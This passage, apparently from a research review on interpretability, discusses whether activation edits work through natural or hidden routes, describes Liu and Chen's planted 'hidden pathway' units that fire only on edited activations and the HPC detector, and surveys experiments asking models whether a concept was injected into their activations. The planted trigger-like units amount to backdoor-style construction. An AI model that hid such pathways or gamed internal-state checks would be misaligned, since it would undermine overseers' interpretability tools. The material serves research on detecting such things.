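Wu, Geiger and colleagues have stronger objections to the evidence from real models. A patch in the feed-forward network made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a patch along the direction in the residual stream. They take the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can remove half of a model's preference by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had argued that measuring the share of the preference removed suits a model that spreads a signal over several components, since three such effects together would change the answer.

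Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues suspect that many directions could pass such a test by reproducing the source's answer, without generalizing to any other fact.

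Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. The layer-8 results could also mean that the feed-forward network has two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, but they think cancellation is unlikely because it would have to occur in layer after layer, and even in networks with random weights. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Neither group could determine how often successful patches work by the wrong route, because no one knew which patches in a real model did so.

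### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The dispute concerned directions that an optimizer had found. In November 2025, Grant and colleagues asked whether other common edits have the same problem. They tested three: adding a difference of averages to activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing that model's activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and patching a different 7-billion-parameter model with a version of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. All three edits produced activations that diverged from natural ones, even where the edits were very good at changing the model's answers.

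Some of this divergence does no harm. If a change v lies in the null space of the next weight matrix W, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the matrix passes on exactly what it would have passed on anyway. The same can hold for a whole stack of layers. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a number, and an edit replaces 3 with 1. The new value may never have occurred alongside the rest of the activation, but the output is the same. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the claim it is meant to support. A change in the null space leaves a claim about the matrix's output intact but can undermine a claim about what individual neurons contribute to it.

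Grant and colleagues illustrate the pernicious kind with a difference of averages, which is also how researchers make most concept vectors. Their example has an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and three neurons:

neuron 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

neuron 2 = h₂ − 0.5

neuron 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

A neuron with a negative result outputs 0. The network adds up the three outputs and returns "class A" if the total is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

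| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B states into A. From (0, 0, 1, 0), it works entirely through neuron 3, which no natural state activates. Moving this edited state to the nearest point between the two A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose total is 0, so the edit no longer works. But from (0, 0, 1, 1), the same vector works through neuron 1, which natural A states also use. A concept vector may therefore work by a natural route in one prompt and an unnatural route in another, and examining the vector alone would not reveal which.

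An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that neuron 3, together with a signal from the context, also contributes to a third answer, C. When the signal is weak, the edited state (0, 0, 1, 0) still produces A. When the signal is 0.9, the edited state produces C, though no natural state would. Ruling out such effects would require testing an edit in every context, which is impossible in practice.

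As a partial remedy they train DAS with an extra penalty, the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch they collect natural activations that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce, and average them into a target h_CL. The loss is

L = ½‖h_patched − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h_CL)

where cos is cosine similarity. It is small when the patched activation is close to the target and points the same way. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the loss restricted to the dimensions that matter for the answer lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches remained more than 99% accurate. Directions trained this way also transferred better to classes that the training had left out.

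The loss shrinks every divergence, harmless or not, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also works only when there is something to train, so it can't correct a concept vector already computed by subtracting averages. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to classify a divergence as harmful for an arbitrary claim.

### Pathways planted on purpose

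In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built unnatural routes into real models, which provided the known cases that had been missing. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks in which the model chooses between two words. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and in the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An edit counts as a success if it makes the model give the source prompt's answer.

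Each planted unit watches a direction u in the input to a feed-forward network several layers after the edit:

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

They set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs exactly 0 in every natural run on these prompts, so the model's answers stay the same. If an edit pushes u·x above b in the later layers, the unit fires and influences the choice of word. Each modified model has 24 such units. For half of them, u is a direction in which natural activations vary a lot, and an edit can trigger these units by going too far in a natural direction. For the other half, u is a direction in which natural activations hardly vary.

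The planted pathways come in four families, which differ in how the units affect the model:

- Silent pathways are new neurons that write directly to the output.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron that has a strong effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and stop each one from leaving its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

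To label an edit, Liu and Chen run it once with the pathways on and once with them off. If the edit succeeds but the model's answer flips when the pathways are off, they call it a wrong-mechanism success. They also label an edit pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin in favor of the model's answer. They made 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations of model, task, position and pathway, including whole-activation patches, differences of averages at strengths from 0.1 to 5, and several kinds of DAS.

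### Why distance from natural states fails

Liu and Chen used the labels to test the obvious warning sign, an edited activation's distance from natural ones. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine success. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Two distance measures did little better than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, and often did worse. One was the distance to the nearest natural activation, the other the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task, where guessing would score 0.5. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

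Liu and Chen suggest that the reason is how far an edit has to move the model. A planted pathway that favors the expected answer lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the model's decision, while an edit that works through the model's own mechanism often has to be larger. Looking only at successful edits therefore compares small edits that used the pathway with large ones that didn't. When Liu and Chen included failed edits and asked which edits the pathways dominated, the nearest-neighbor distance did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.84, though researchers rarely need to know why an edit failed.

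Distance also can't distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each distance measure to catch 90% of the pernicious edits. At that setting, every measure also flagged at least 93% of the harmless edits in the null space. Grant and colleagues had proposed an approximate test that adds the unnatural part of an edit to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. At the same 90% setting, this test flagged only 4% of the harmless edits. In the language models, though, its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

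### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

The detector that Liu and Chen propose, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), ignores the edited activation and examines what happens after it. The computation has four steps:

1. For each possible answer, record the range of every later feed-forward neuron in natural runs that give this answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Make the edit and note the answer and its margin, m, over the alternative.
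3. Run the edit again, layer by layer, and force every neuron that leaves the range for this answer back to the nearest value inside it. Note the new margin for the same answer, m_clamped.
4. Divide the lost margin by the median margin of natural runs, m_typical.

HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / m_typical

Suppose natural runs typically have a margin of 4. An edit produces "she" with a margin of 6, and clamping the neurons reduces the margin to 1. HPC is then (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25, so out-of-range activity contributed 5 to the margin, more than the typical natural margin. A change in the null space doesn't affect the later neurons, so its HPC is 0.

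The method requires no knowledge of any planted pathway. The next table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each family across the four models and two tasks, counting only successful edits. The last column is for a variant that, before clamping, moves each layer's activation to the nearest point on a flat surface fitted to the 30 closest natural activations with the same answer.

| Pathway family | Distance to local surface | HPC | HPC with local surface |
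|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the upper three rows result partly from the experiment's design. These pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what HPC detects. With silent pathways, clamping the new neurons to their natural value of 0 is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to create the labels. They treat these families as sanity checks and the in-range family as the real test.

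Clamping mostly fails on in-range pathways, because no neuron has an abnormal value to correct. The local surface helps because it accounts for combinations of values. It raised the score from 0.70 to 0.85 on the gender task in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.63 to 0.85 on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, where no detector was reliably better than chance. Edits to Qwen2.5-7B seldom changed the pronoun, so only 6 of its 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

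Scores for a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more trustworthy, and HPC's advantage over distance persisted across random seeds.

HPC would be hard to apply to a model's reports about implants because it needs natural runs that end in the same answer. Thousands of prompts lead naturally to "he" or "she", but when a model reports that someone has implanted a concept, the only unedited runs with the same answer are false positives. These may be too few, or too different, to define a normal range.

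### Optimizers prefer the hidden route

The planted pathways also allowed a controlled test of whether DAS works by an unnatural route. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained silent, hijack or distributed pathways. On the gender task, these pathways dominated 81–100% of DAS's successes in every model. The shares were lower on the agreement task, from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute GPT-2's low share to its strong natural signal for agreement, which means that optimization gains little from using other routes.

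A direction learned without any pathways present could still work through them once they were added. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied the learned direction, at up to four times its normal size, to models with these pathways. In the two Pythia models, pathways dominated 39% to 63% of the successes on the gender task. This matters for implants because researchers often multiply a concept vector by 4 or more. However, the percentages don't apply to implants, because many of the planted units were designed to fire when an edit overshoots.

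They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. Any remaining success should come from somewhere other than the main natural signal. On the gender task in GPT-2, the restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, always through a planted pathway.

Liu and Chen tried penalizing unnatural activity in the later layers, but only in GPT-2. When the search was unrestricted, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share of successes on the gender task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the search was restricted, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but pathways still dominated 92–100% of those that remained.

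### The same test on unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways can't show how often unnatural routes occur in unaltered models, so Liu and Chen ran HPC on the original four models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. For whole-activation patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, these made up on average at most 0.8% of successful edits in any model and task. For differences of averages, the average share never exceeded 0.2%, even with strengths up to 5.

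This result is the most reassuring so far for edits that resemble implants. But these edits changed one token and affected a choice between two words, whereas many implants continue through a whole reply.

Restricted DAS gave different results in the two models. In Pythia-6.9B, it had 2,232 successes when it excluded the DAS direction and only the single most variable natural direction, and none had an HPC above 1. This supports the view of Wu, Geiger and colleagues that a genuine signal can extend well beyond a few main directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1. All of them came from edits to the last token at layer 20, and they pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because without a planted pathway to switch off they can't confirm that the route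 is unnatural. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which would distort the score.

The low rates elsewhere rule out only some kinds of unnatural route. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when it kept them in range. HPC also checks only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention or another position.

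## Experiments that ask the model whether a concept was implanted

The experiments on hidden pathways scored an edit by its effect on an ordinary answer, such as "he" or "she". Researchers can also ask a model directly whether someone has put a concept into its activations and, if so, which concept. They leave the activations unchanged on some trials, so they can count false positives as well as correct reports and missed implants.

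### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey introduced this test in 2025. In his prompt, a person claiming to be an interpretability researcher tells the model that half of the trials will include an injected "thought" about a specific word. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the person asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy and bread. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, affirmed an injected thought and named the right concept or a closely related one. The reply also could not name the concept before affirming the injected thought, so a reply that began with "bread" failed.

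At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, or about ten out of 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%. The 20% figure is probably an overestimate, because Lindsey picked the best setting after seeing the results for all of them. In 100 control trials without an implant, neither Opus 4.1 nor any of the other publicly released Claude models reported one.

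The model failed in several ways. Besides missing weak implants, it sometimes denied an implant in words that the implant had clearly influenced. For example, an "ocean" vector produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At a high strength, a "vegetables" vector made the model write that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". With implants in later layers, the model sometimes denied an injected thought, abruptly wrote the word for the implanted concept and then changed its answer.

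Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal, though it had some success with every category Lindsey tried, including verbs, countries and famous people. Claude Opus 4 performed about as well as Opus 4.1, but among the other models, more capable ones were not reliably better. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, often reported implants that weren't there. None named implants correctly more often than it raised false alarms.

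### Four criteria for introspection

A correct report could come about in many ways, and Lindsey doesn't count all of them as introspection. He requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy means that the description is true.
- Grounding means that the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
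- Internality means that this influence runs inside the model. A model that writes three sentences about bread and then concludes that it must be thinking about bread fails this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation means that the model first represents the fact that it has a certain thought, and its report comes from that representation.

The last criterion is the hardest to define. Suppose an implant makes the word "love" more likely, and someone asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the implant supplies "love". The sentence is true and depends on the implant, but the model need not have detected the thought before producing the word.

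The experiment tests the first three criteria fairly directly. Comparing the model's report with the researcher's label tests accuracy, and comparing trials with and without an implant tests grounding. The rule about word order tests internality, because the model has to affirm the implant before its own text could reveal the concept.

Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect. Injecting a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should also make the model more likely to say "yes" when asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey therefore infers an intermediate step in which the model represents something about its own state, perhaps only that it is unusual.

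This makes the "yes" the informative part of the reply. The implant is still active when the model goes on to name the injected thought, and it pushes the model toward the right word, as steering always does. The criteria also cover only whether a concept is present and what it is. When Opus 4.1 added that a thought felt "overly intense", Lindsey could not check the claim and suspected confabulation.

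### Controls for simpler explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the vectors make the model say yes to anything. To test this, Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. Small models can fail this control, however. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that implants shifted Llama-3.1-8B toward "yes" just as much on factual questions like these as on the question about an injected thought.

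The control is also weaker than it looks, because a model may be much less confident about its own state than about the fact that humans can't breathe underwater. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without describing the experiment, implants raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two of the replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. So when the question is vague, an implant can produce many extra yes answers that have little to do with the implanted concept.

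Another possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to read "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice", so the model could mention bread without reporting an implant. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in nine of 50 trials (18%). This is close to the original result, but 50 trials are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

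Lindsey also injected vectors pointing in random directions. The model reported none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 of 100. So a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the results at strengths 2 and 4. But at strength 4, the model reported reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, about as often as the originals. For both random and reversed vectors, the words the model named had no apparent pattern and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words even when it had really detected a change.

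A model may therefore notice an implant without knowing what it is, so *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which reuses Lindsey's prompt on open models, scores noticing and naming separately. These controls do not rule out some other explanations. For example, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) proposes that models detect only that something is abnormal, whether the cause is in their activations or in their input.

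### Telling an implant from the text on the page

Concept vectors come from prompts that contain the concept word, so an implant might just make the model process its input as if that word were there. To test this, Lindsey gave the model an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected a concept only at that sentence's tokens. In one run, he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence. In a separate run with the same implant, he asked it to repeat the sentence. Both prompts ended with "Answer immediately."

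For the first question, a judge read the model's answer and picked the most related word from a list of ten, one of which was the implanted concept. An answer unrelated to the implant would match it 10% of the time. For the second question, the reply had to contain the whole sentence word for word. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentence and concept, tried strengths up to 16, and counted a pair as a success only if both answers were right.

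Every model he tested scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again scored highest. Opus 4.1 did best when he implanted the concept at the same layer as in the injected-thought experiment. So at moderate strengths, the implant influences what the model says it is thinking about without impairing its access to the text.

Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising. Earlier layers hold information about the exact tokens and later ones hold more abstract content, so different attention heads could retrieve the sentence and the concept. The model would only have to use the right heads for each question. In this experiment, Lindsey also doesn't ask the model whether anything unusual has happened. A model with a "bread" vector added to its activations could answer "bread" in the same way as the model in the "love" example, without representing that it has a thought about bread. The result also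 depends on the wording, since performance dropped substantially when Lindsey removed "Answer immediately."

### An implant that ends before the question

In the injected-thought experiment, the implant is still active while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the implant before asking the model about it. Their method relies on the cache, which stores what each layer computed for earlier tokens in a form that later tokens' attention heads can read, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

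They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening message and a reply they had written in advance. Then they stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The injection's effects remained only in the cache. The model couldn't infer the concept from its own words, because the scripted reply was the same on every trial.

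They began the answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes", instead of sampling replies. The probability can reveal changes too small to show up in a few hundred sampled answers. In some runs, the opening message also included a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities below are averages over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector.

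| Prompt | "Yes" without an implant | "Yes" with an implant |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Informative document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document made the model far more sensitive to the implant. An implant multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. If the document had only made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, it should have raised both columns by a similar factor. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect.

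Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities the way the model normally converts its final layer's. With an implant, "yes" became more likely from about layer 48 and approached certainty around layers 58 to 62, before the last few layers sharply reduced its probability. A test based only on sampled answers can therefore miss information about an implant that is present in the intermediate layers.

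### How much depends on the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, pairing each of four descriptions of the intervention with one of five documents or with no document. They scored each prompt by averaging the probability of "yes" when a concept was implanted and the probability of "no" when none was, so guessing gives 50%.

When the prompt correctly described the intervention as a change to activations, the informative document gave 70%. The other documents, which included filler text of the same length, a cheerful text about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology, gave at most 57%. This suggests that the content of the informative document mattered. But the same document gave 84% when the prompt falsely described the intervention as retraining the model's weights, so the model's reports evidently don't depend on recognizing what kind of change was made.

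A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", also reached 84%, using the meaningless filler text. The model could answer yes to this question just because the concept was salient, without detecting that anyone had implanted it.

The informative document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its score from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because it made the model report an implant on 97% of the trials that had none. The document did help Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 88.6% with it, but other documents worked about as well. Detection rates therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, and the best prompt for one model can be among the worst for another.

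The experiment also confirms that Lindsey's factual control is weak. The implants changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by as much as 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the question about an implant was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the model's answers to the confusing questions shifted more than its answer about the implant.

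### What 1.05 bits means

To find out whether the model also carried information about which concept it had received, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say "bread" wouldn't help the model pick the right number. They read the probability of each number from layer 62, excluded the "no injection" option and computed the mutual information between the implant and the answer:

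I = H(answer) − H(answer | implant)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before the implanted concept is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. If the answers don't depend on the implants, the two terms are equal and I is 0. If there are nine equally common implants and each always leads to a different answer, I reaches its maximum, log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

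With the accurate description of the intervention, the informative document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Telling nine concepts apart takes 3.17 bits, so the model had about a third of the information it needed. On average, that is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to between four and five. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum.

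Mutual information also doesn't measure correctness. A model that always answered "death" when love was implanted and "love" when death was implanted would score the same as if it had answered both correctly, because the implant could still be identified from its answers. The results for single concepts show what makes up the 1.05 bits.

| Implanted concept | Probability of the right answer | Average probability of that answer across all nine implants |
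|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average probability of the right answer is about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Most of this comes from "programming" and "truth", which also had relatively high probabilities when the implant was something else. A "bread" implant made "bread" no more likely than other implants did. So the signal identifies only some of the concepts.

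Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that shuffling the list rules out a simple bias toward saying the concept word, but that the concept could still persist in the cache and make its entry on the list stand out. They conclude that the model can report concept-specific interventions, but they don't claim that it monitors its own states in the sense of Lindsey's fourth criterion.

### Training a model to detect steering

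Lindsey left open whether training would make detection more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models on 500 concepts, injected at strengths from 0.5 to 16. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept and the correct response was to name it. In a quarter, they injected one concept while the prompt suggested another. The rest were split equally between random vectors and no injection, and the correct response to both was a denial. To preserve the models' other abilities, they included as many ordinary instruction-following examples as detection examples.

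They then tested the models on 121 concepts that weren't in the training set, including violins, betrayal, chess notation and words in 13 languages. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of implants, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2%. It had no false positives in 125 trials without an injection. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of implants after the same training.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected detection to be learnable because a simple calculation is enough for it. Suppose natural activations at the edited position vary around an average μ, with a spread described by the covariance matrix Σ. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the best detector for a known vector v computes a weighted sum of the activation's values and raises an alarm when the sum is high:

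s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

How well this works depends on α√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), the size of the implant measured in standard deviations of natural variation. If a number normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 and an implant adds 6, the implant shifts it by three standard deviations. The formula predicts that detection will rise sharply once the implant exceeds the natural variation. The trained Gemma 2 9B matched this prediction, detecting no implants at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

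Gemma also rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Its training examples had taught it to do this, so this is not evidence of good judgment. Adding a random vector is a real edit to the activations, so "no injected thoughts detected" is a false statement about what the researchers did. The model had learned to report vectors that resemble the concept vectors in its training set.

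Tests with other vectors support this reading. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa scaled concept vectors from different methods to the same length, Gemma detected 91% of those from logistic-regression probes, which closely resemble the standard vectors. It detected 64% of those from ridge regression, which are less similar to the standard vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.699), and only 1% of first principal components, which point in a very different direction. This detector would probably miss a concept added by an unfamiliar method, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would respond to a concept the model had reached by itself.

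Training also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost less. Detection did not help the models resist steering. When the researchers steered Gemma toward a particular wrong answer to a factual question, the trained version gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original.

### Training a model to locate an implant

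Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because they had found that small models answered them with a bias. Instead, they injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and trained models to say which one. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama-1B, rose from 9.6%, about the 10% expected from guessing, to 60.6%. Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised it only to 14.9%.

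The paper also reports that the skill transferred to a task the model had not trained on, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger implant. The score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Before training, the model tended to pick the weaker implant, so most of the gain could come from losing that tendency. The 52.2% is from a version trained to name the concept as well as the sentence, while the version that located 60.6% of the implants scored only 47.8% on the comparison. At the best settings both versions chose correctly every time, so some transfer is likely, but the averages are weak evidence for a general ability to read internal states.

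Locating an implant may not require much of a model. In the nine-sentence test by Rubin and colleagues, where chance is 11.1%, the fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time without special training when the vector was implanted at the first layer. A simple probe reached 99.1%. The probe also beat chance on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It found the right sentence 31.5% of the time from a token just after the list of sentences, and 21.5% of the time from a token 256 tokens later.

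Attention spreads traces of an edit to later tokens in any such network, so a model can learn to use those traces without any broader access to its own computation. Rubin and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the model uses the same traces as the probe. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the layer, falling to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead.

### How often an alarm would be right

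In these experiments, researchers implant a concept in a large share of the trials, often half. If someone used a model's reports to look for tampering, nearly all conversations would be untouched. The share of reported implants that are real would then depend mostly on the false-positive rate, which small experiments measure poorly.

Lindsey's result of zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true false-positive rate up to about 3%. If the rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 100 independent trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

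Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains an implant, that the model detects 20% of implants, and that its false-positive rate really is 3%. Among 100,000 conversations the counts would be:

| Conversations | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an implant | 100 | 20 |
| Without an implant | 99,900 | 2,997 |

Only 20 of 3,017 alarms, or 0.7%, would be true. With implants in half of the conversations, the same detector would be right in 87% of its alarms. The general formula, for a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and a share b of conversations with an implant, is

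share of true alarms = d·b / ( d·b + f·(1 − b) )

The true false-positive rate could be far below 3%, in which case a much larger share of the alarms would be true. At 0.1%, about one in six would be true. For half of them to be true, the rate would have to be about 0.02%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 15,000 implant-free trials with no false alarms.

Even with 95.5% detection, most of the trained Qwen model's alarms could be false. It had no false positives in 125 trials, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2.4%. At that rate, only about 4% of its alarms would be true. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did record false positives in Gemma, on 4% to 6% of clean trials, when they varied the position of the injected token.

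## Other explanations for a model's report of an implant

When a model reports implants more often than it raises false alarms, its reports must depend on the implant. But an implant changes much of what a model computes, and several of those changes could produce the answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought" without the model detecting anything about its own state. Researchers have tested several such explanations, mostly on open models, because outsiders can't edit Claude's activations.

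### A push toward "yes"

An implant might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept into the tokens of one sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Instead of sampling answers, they recorded the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two logits measures which answer the model favors, and by how much:

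L = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln( p(yes) / p(no) )

Without an implant, L was −3.96, so "no" was about 50 times as likely as "yes". Detection accuracy after correcting for this preference was 97.3% for the strongest implants at the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

Then they injected the same vectors and asked factual questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat. The strongest first-layer implants raised L by 3.19 on the question about an injected thought and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection in this model was therefore a general shift toward "yes". The 97.3% is also misleading about what the model would say, because L rises only from −3.96 to −0.77, which leaves "no" as the likelier answer.

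A shift toward "yes" can't help a model choose between two sentences, so Hahami and colleagues also injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time. It could also find the one altered sentence among ten with up to 88% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made at later layers. The model's answers can depend on which sentence contains an implant and how strong the implant is, even though its yes-or-no answers are uninformative.

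Larger models do better on the factual control. Lindsey found no general rise in "yes" answers in Claude Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) found little rise in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked each model 20 factual or personal questions in 15,000 trials with implants. Among the questions that a model normally answered with "no", only one per model rose above 3% "yes". For Qwen, that question was whether it had a special interest in fruits, and it answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials.

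However, counting "yes" answers can miss a shift in L. Suppose an implant adds 4 to L on every question. If L starts at −10, it rises to −6, and the probability of "yes" is still 0.2%. If L starts at −2, it rises to 2, and the probability rises from 12% to 88%. L may start very low when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, and closer to zero when it is asked about an injected thought.

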